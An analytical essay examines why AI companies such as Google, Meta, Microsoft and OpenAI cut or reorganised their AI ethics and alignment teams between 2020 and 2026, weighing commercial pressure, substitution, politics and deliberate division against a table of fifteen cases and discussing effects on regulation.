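Managers may have deliberately set the ethics and alignment teams against each other. If so, there should be evidence of intent, such as a memo about using one team to discredit the other, or testimony from a former employee who took part.

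Substitution means that one team loses resources because the other gains them. If this happened, a cut to one team should coincide with growth in the other at the same company.

If a common cause such as commercial pressure was behind the cuts to both teams, it would hurt any team that slows down a product or earns no money, whatever the team worries about. Companies with only one of the two teams would cut it too, especially when money is short or a rival is ahead.

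Finally, a change in political climate may have made the "fairness" label a liability. A company that sells to a government hostile to "fairness" might close its fairness team and keep its alignment team, or keep the same people under a new name. If this explanation is right, the closure or renaming should come after the political change.

The explanations can overlap. Suppose a company has 20 ethics staff and 20 alignment staff. If it ends up with 10 and 30, that would suggest it replaced ethics staff with alignment staff, while 10 and 10 would suggest a common cause. A result of 10 and 20 would be harder to interpret, because the company spent less on the two teams overall and its managers also chose to make all the cuts in ethics.

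### Fifteen cuts and transfers

The table below lists the main cuts and transfers from 2020 to 2026. It includes a July 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI, in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes this as an attempt to integrate the safety and research teams.

A row counts as "common cause" only if evidence other than the company's own explanation points to money or products, and the other side did not visibly gain.

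| Date | Company and team | Side | Company's reason or description | Other side within twelve months | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | Google, both leads of Ethical AI | Ethics | Gebru resigned; Mitchell broke security rules | No gain reported | None of the four |
| Sept 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Ethics | Teams for specific issues work better | No alignment team known | Common cause |
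| Nov 2022 | Twitter, ethics team | Ethics | Layoffs put the company on a "healthy path" | No alignment team known | Unclear: common cause or politics |
| Oct 2022 to Mar 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Ethics | Product teams take on more of the work | No alignment team known | Common cause |
| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Ethics | Staff move closer to core products | No alignment team known | Common cause |
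| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, trust and safety division | Present harms | Three new teams divide up the risks | Superalignment closed in May 2024 | Unclear: possible substitution |
| Early 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Ethics | Work moves to the centre of trust and safety | DeepMind formed AI Safety and Alignment | Unclear: possible substitution |
| Apr 2024 | Google, Responsible AI researchers | Ethics | Staff move closer to where models are built | Joined alignment staff in DeepMind | None of the four |
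| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Alignment | Researchers join other teams | No gain reported | Common cause |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Catastrophic risk | Some research continues elsewhere | About a year later, one ethicist hired and a mental-health research lead gone | Common cause |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Disputed | Members move to other jobs | Head of ethics left | None of the four |
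| July 2026 | OpenAI, safety teams | Both | Training and releases have sped up | Head of alignment took charge of them | Unclear: possible substitution |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Catastrophic risk | Denies disbanding it | Head of ethics left | Common cause |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, head of ethics | Ethics | No single ethics chief in future | Preparedness lost its separate leader | Unclear: possible common cause |
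| Sept 2026 | Google, AI Responsibility | Both | Responsibility teams move closer together | Alignment organisation probably stayed in DeepMind | Unclear: possible common cause |

Six of the fifteen rows fit a common cause. Three others might fit substitution, Twitter's might be political, and two may have had a commercial cause. The remaining three fit none of the explanations. No row clearly fits substitution, politics or deliberate division.

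Three of the six are ethics teams at Meta and Microsoft, and the other three are groups at OpenAI that worked on advanced AI. The evidence that both sides lose to commercial pressure therefore comes mainly from comparing different companies. OpenAI in the summer of 2026 comes closest to a single company cutting both, but its head of ethics may simply have wanted to leave. 波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, reports that OpenAI will not have a single ethics chief again, so the company at least decided not to replace her. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the summer's departures mostly to strategy before an expected IPO. One of its sources calls them an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders.

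Some of the six also have other possible explanations. Superalignment's co-leader had helped to dismiss the chief executive. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the founder of Preparedness, from that team to a different research job in 2024. The approaching share sale can't explain his move.

Mission Alignment is hard to classify, because it may have been a communications team, although Gizmodo treats it as the apparent successor to Superalignment.

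### The three possible cases of substitution

Google's break-up of Responsible Innovation has the most suspicious timing, because DeepMind had an AI Safety and Alignment organisation within weeks. But nobody on the ethics side appears to have lost a job, and the new organisation's first priorities included bias and child safety. If money moved between the teams, some of it still paid for work on present harms.

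The 2023 change at OpenAI is weaker evidence, because Superalignment had too few processors and closed five months later. The July 2026 change gave Glaese, the head of alignment, more authority. But much of what Glaese took over was not ethics work, because the departing head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had already been responsible for model alignment and preparedness tests, according to TNW.

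In his memo, Chen gave a commercial reason for that change. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote, and the time between releases had shrunk, according to WIRED. The memo is more useful evidence than a public statement because Chen was explaining the change to his own staff, though managers also choose their words carefully in such memos.

Companies have justified moving ethics and alignment teams in much the same way, by saying that specialists should sit closer to the people building products or models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes the best case for this, arguing that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", while a specialist among the engineers may get a fault fixed. But a specialist who reports to the head of a product team also depends on that person for pay and promotion.

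### Commercial pressure does not always lead to cuts

Almost any cut will seem to fit the explanation that both teams lost to products, because AI companies are nearly always under commercial pressure. A fair test would also require the explanation to account for why that pressure leads to cuts at some times and not at others.

Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued that building the next generation of models takes so much capital that a company must either look normal to investors or belong to a firm that already has the money. A company can afford to promise 20% of its computing power to safety when the total is small, but investors will question that promise when the total runs to billions of dollars. Interconnects compared the departures from OpenAI with Google's dismissal of its ethics leads in 2020, and expected Anthropic to face the same conflict eventually.

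Google was under pressure before its 2026 reorganisation. Its flagship Gemini model was months late, critics said the company was turning research into products too slowly, and chatbots threatened its search advertising, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). This does not show why Google moved the AI Responsibility team to global affairs in particular.

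Anthropic is so far a counterexample. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026, after filing to sell shares, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Alignment work therefore grew at the expense of product development rather than the ethics team.

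This is Anthropic's own account of a decision that makes the company look good, but a six-week delay is a significant disadvantage when rivals are only months apart. The ethics side may still have lost ground relative to alignment. The projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Safeguards staff also deal with current abuse, but Mathur mentions no extra people for Societal Impacts.

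### Closures make news and hiring does not

Reporters often hear about team closures from angry former members, but they usually don't cover gradual hiring. If a company closed an ethics team of ten and hired twelve alignment researchers over the next year, a table built from news reports would show the loss but not the gain. A clear case of replacing one group with the other would then look like the effect of a common cause, such as a shift toward products.

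Budgets would settle whether companies set the two sides against each other or both lost to products, but companies keep their budgets secret. Headcounts like Olson's don't count computing power, and a company could move processors from one team to the other without cutting anyone from either.

Reporters also watch some companies more closely than others. Seven of the fifteen rows concern OpenAI, and three of those are from a single summer. Twelve months have not yet passed for the 2026 rows, so the other side may still gain.

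### Evidence of intent

Nobody appears to have published a memo, court exhibit or first-hand account showing that managers set an ethics team and an alignment team against each other. The internal statements that have come out, including John Montgomery's recorded remarks at Microsoft and Chen's memo, are about products, as was Rosie Campbell's testimony about OpenAI. Such evidence may exist, but anyone who claims there was a plan should be able to produce it.

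Daniel Kokotajlo came closest to describing interference by managers when he told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff influenced what researchers could publish. But he did not say the company used ethics researchers to do this.

A company can still exploit a dispute it did not start. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said people should focus on current problems, such as how to make AI-generated content detectable, rather than on "speculative future risks" from AI. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* doubts that Meta cares about present harms and suggests that stirring up the dispute is a good way to prevent any regulation.

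Transformer is written by someone on the safety side and infers the motive from the benefit. Clegg may have believed what he said, as many ethics researchers do. But Meta had closed one ethics team in 2022 and broke up another in 2023. Whatever he intended, publicly agreeing with the ethics side's argument did not oblige Meta to keep paying for its work.

### The political changes of 2025

Governments changed which AI risks they wanted studied. When Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. A new British government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after JD Vance, the American vice-president, called for less regulation at a summit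 in Paris. The institute would study dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, get a new team on criminal misuse, and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected what the institute had always focused on, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a Fairness Innovation Challenge (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). His claim about the institute's focus is hard to reconcile with Sunak's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

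The British institute is the clearest documented case of an organisation dropping one side's subject and expanding work closer to the other's, although no budget shows that money moved between them. The change most benefited a third group, people who treat AI as a matter of national security and competition. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* describes this group alongside people who fear catastrophe and people who fight present harms.

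In the United States, the government began dropping both sides' vocabulary. In early March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement, according to Biometric Update. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and dropped work on labelling synthetic content, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The administration later removed "Safety" from the institute's name, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. In 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of the partners' consortium, which would focus on innovation and adoption, according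 to The National (2026).

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treated "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts a model's answers. The order gave any company hoping to sell models to the government a reason to avoid calling its work "fairness", though it did not forbid companies to employ ethics teams.

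These changes cannot explain most of the cuts, because ten of the fifteen rows date from before 2025 and none from 2025 itself. The five from 2026 do not fit the pattern either, since OpenAI lost its ethicist but also changed or closed groups concerned with catastrophic risk. Twitter's 2022 layoffs may have had a political motive, as Rumman Chowdhury suspected, but it would have been the new owner's.

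No company in the table seems to have cited the order, the new NIST agreement or the British decision as a reason for a cut. Some had dealings with the institutes. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) lists Meta as a member of the American consortium and says Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with NIST. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the renaming. In it, Dario Amodei praised AI's usefulness to public services and promised further work with the institute, but did not mention bias.

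A company's silence is weak evidence here, because a company that dropped fairness work to please a government would have little reason to say so. It could also drop the work without closing a team, by asking the same staff to test for "neutrality" instead of "fairness".

### Does the quarrel help companies avoid regulation?

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner are researchers at Georgetown University, and Toner had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), they argue that both sides want regulation but spend their effort attacking each other, which helps to "clear the field" for lobbyists. When one expert calls a danger urgent and another calls it hype, legislators have a good excuse to do nothing.

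The veto of a 2024 California bill shows how an argument about present harms can count against a law on catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have put safety requirements on the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which ethics researchers often ask about. Interconnects agrees with this objection but suspects that the main reasons for the veto were political. In that case, Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if the two sides had agreed.

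The reply is that both sides have supported the same laws. Transformer gives the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as examples. Arnold and Toner list several further measures that either side could support for its own reasons:

- More AI experts in government
- Better ways to measure what a system can do and how dangerous it is
- Independent audits
- A public system for tracking incidents
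- Compulsory disclosure of training data and test results
- Clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm

An auditor with access to a model before release could check it for racial bias and help with weapons, but a regulator that employs no engineers can't check for either.

Europe's experience gives good reason to doubt that the quarrel has much effect on legislation. European legislators agreed on the AI Act after the loudest public arguments of 2023, while dozens of American bills stalled. Researchers on both continents read the same open letters, so the difference probably has more to do with the legislatures and the lobbying. Even in Europe, industry groups had two-thirds of the meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament in 2023, according to figures quoted by Transformer.

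Opponents of regulation also do not need to favour one side. Arnold and Toner cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". Because the manifesto attacks both camps, it was probably not an attempt to split them.

A company with a strong alignment team is not always an ally of people who fear catastrophe. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. He says it would let a court halt the training of a dangerous model only on proof of an imminent risk, and would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin takes catastrophic risk seriously and wants the power to stop a dangerous model, so he objects to a company limiting its regulators this much. Ethics researchers have made the same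 complaint for years.
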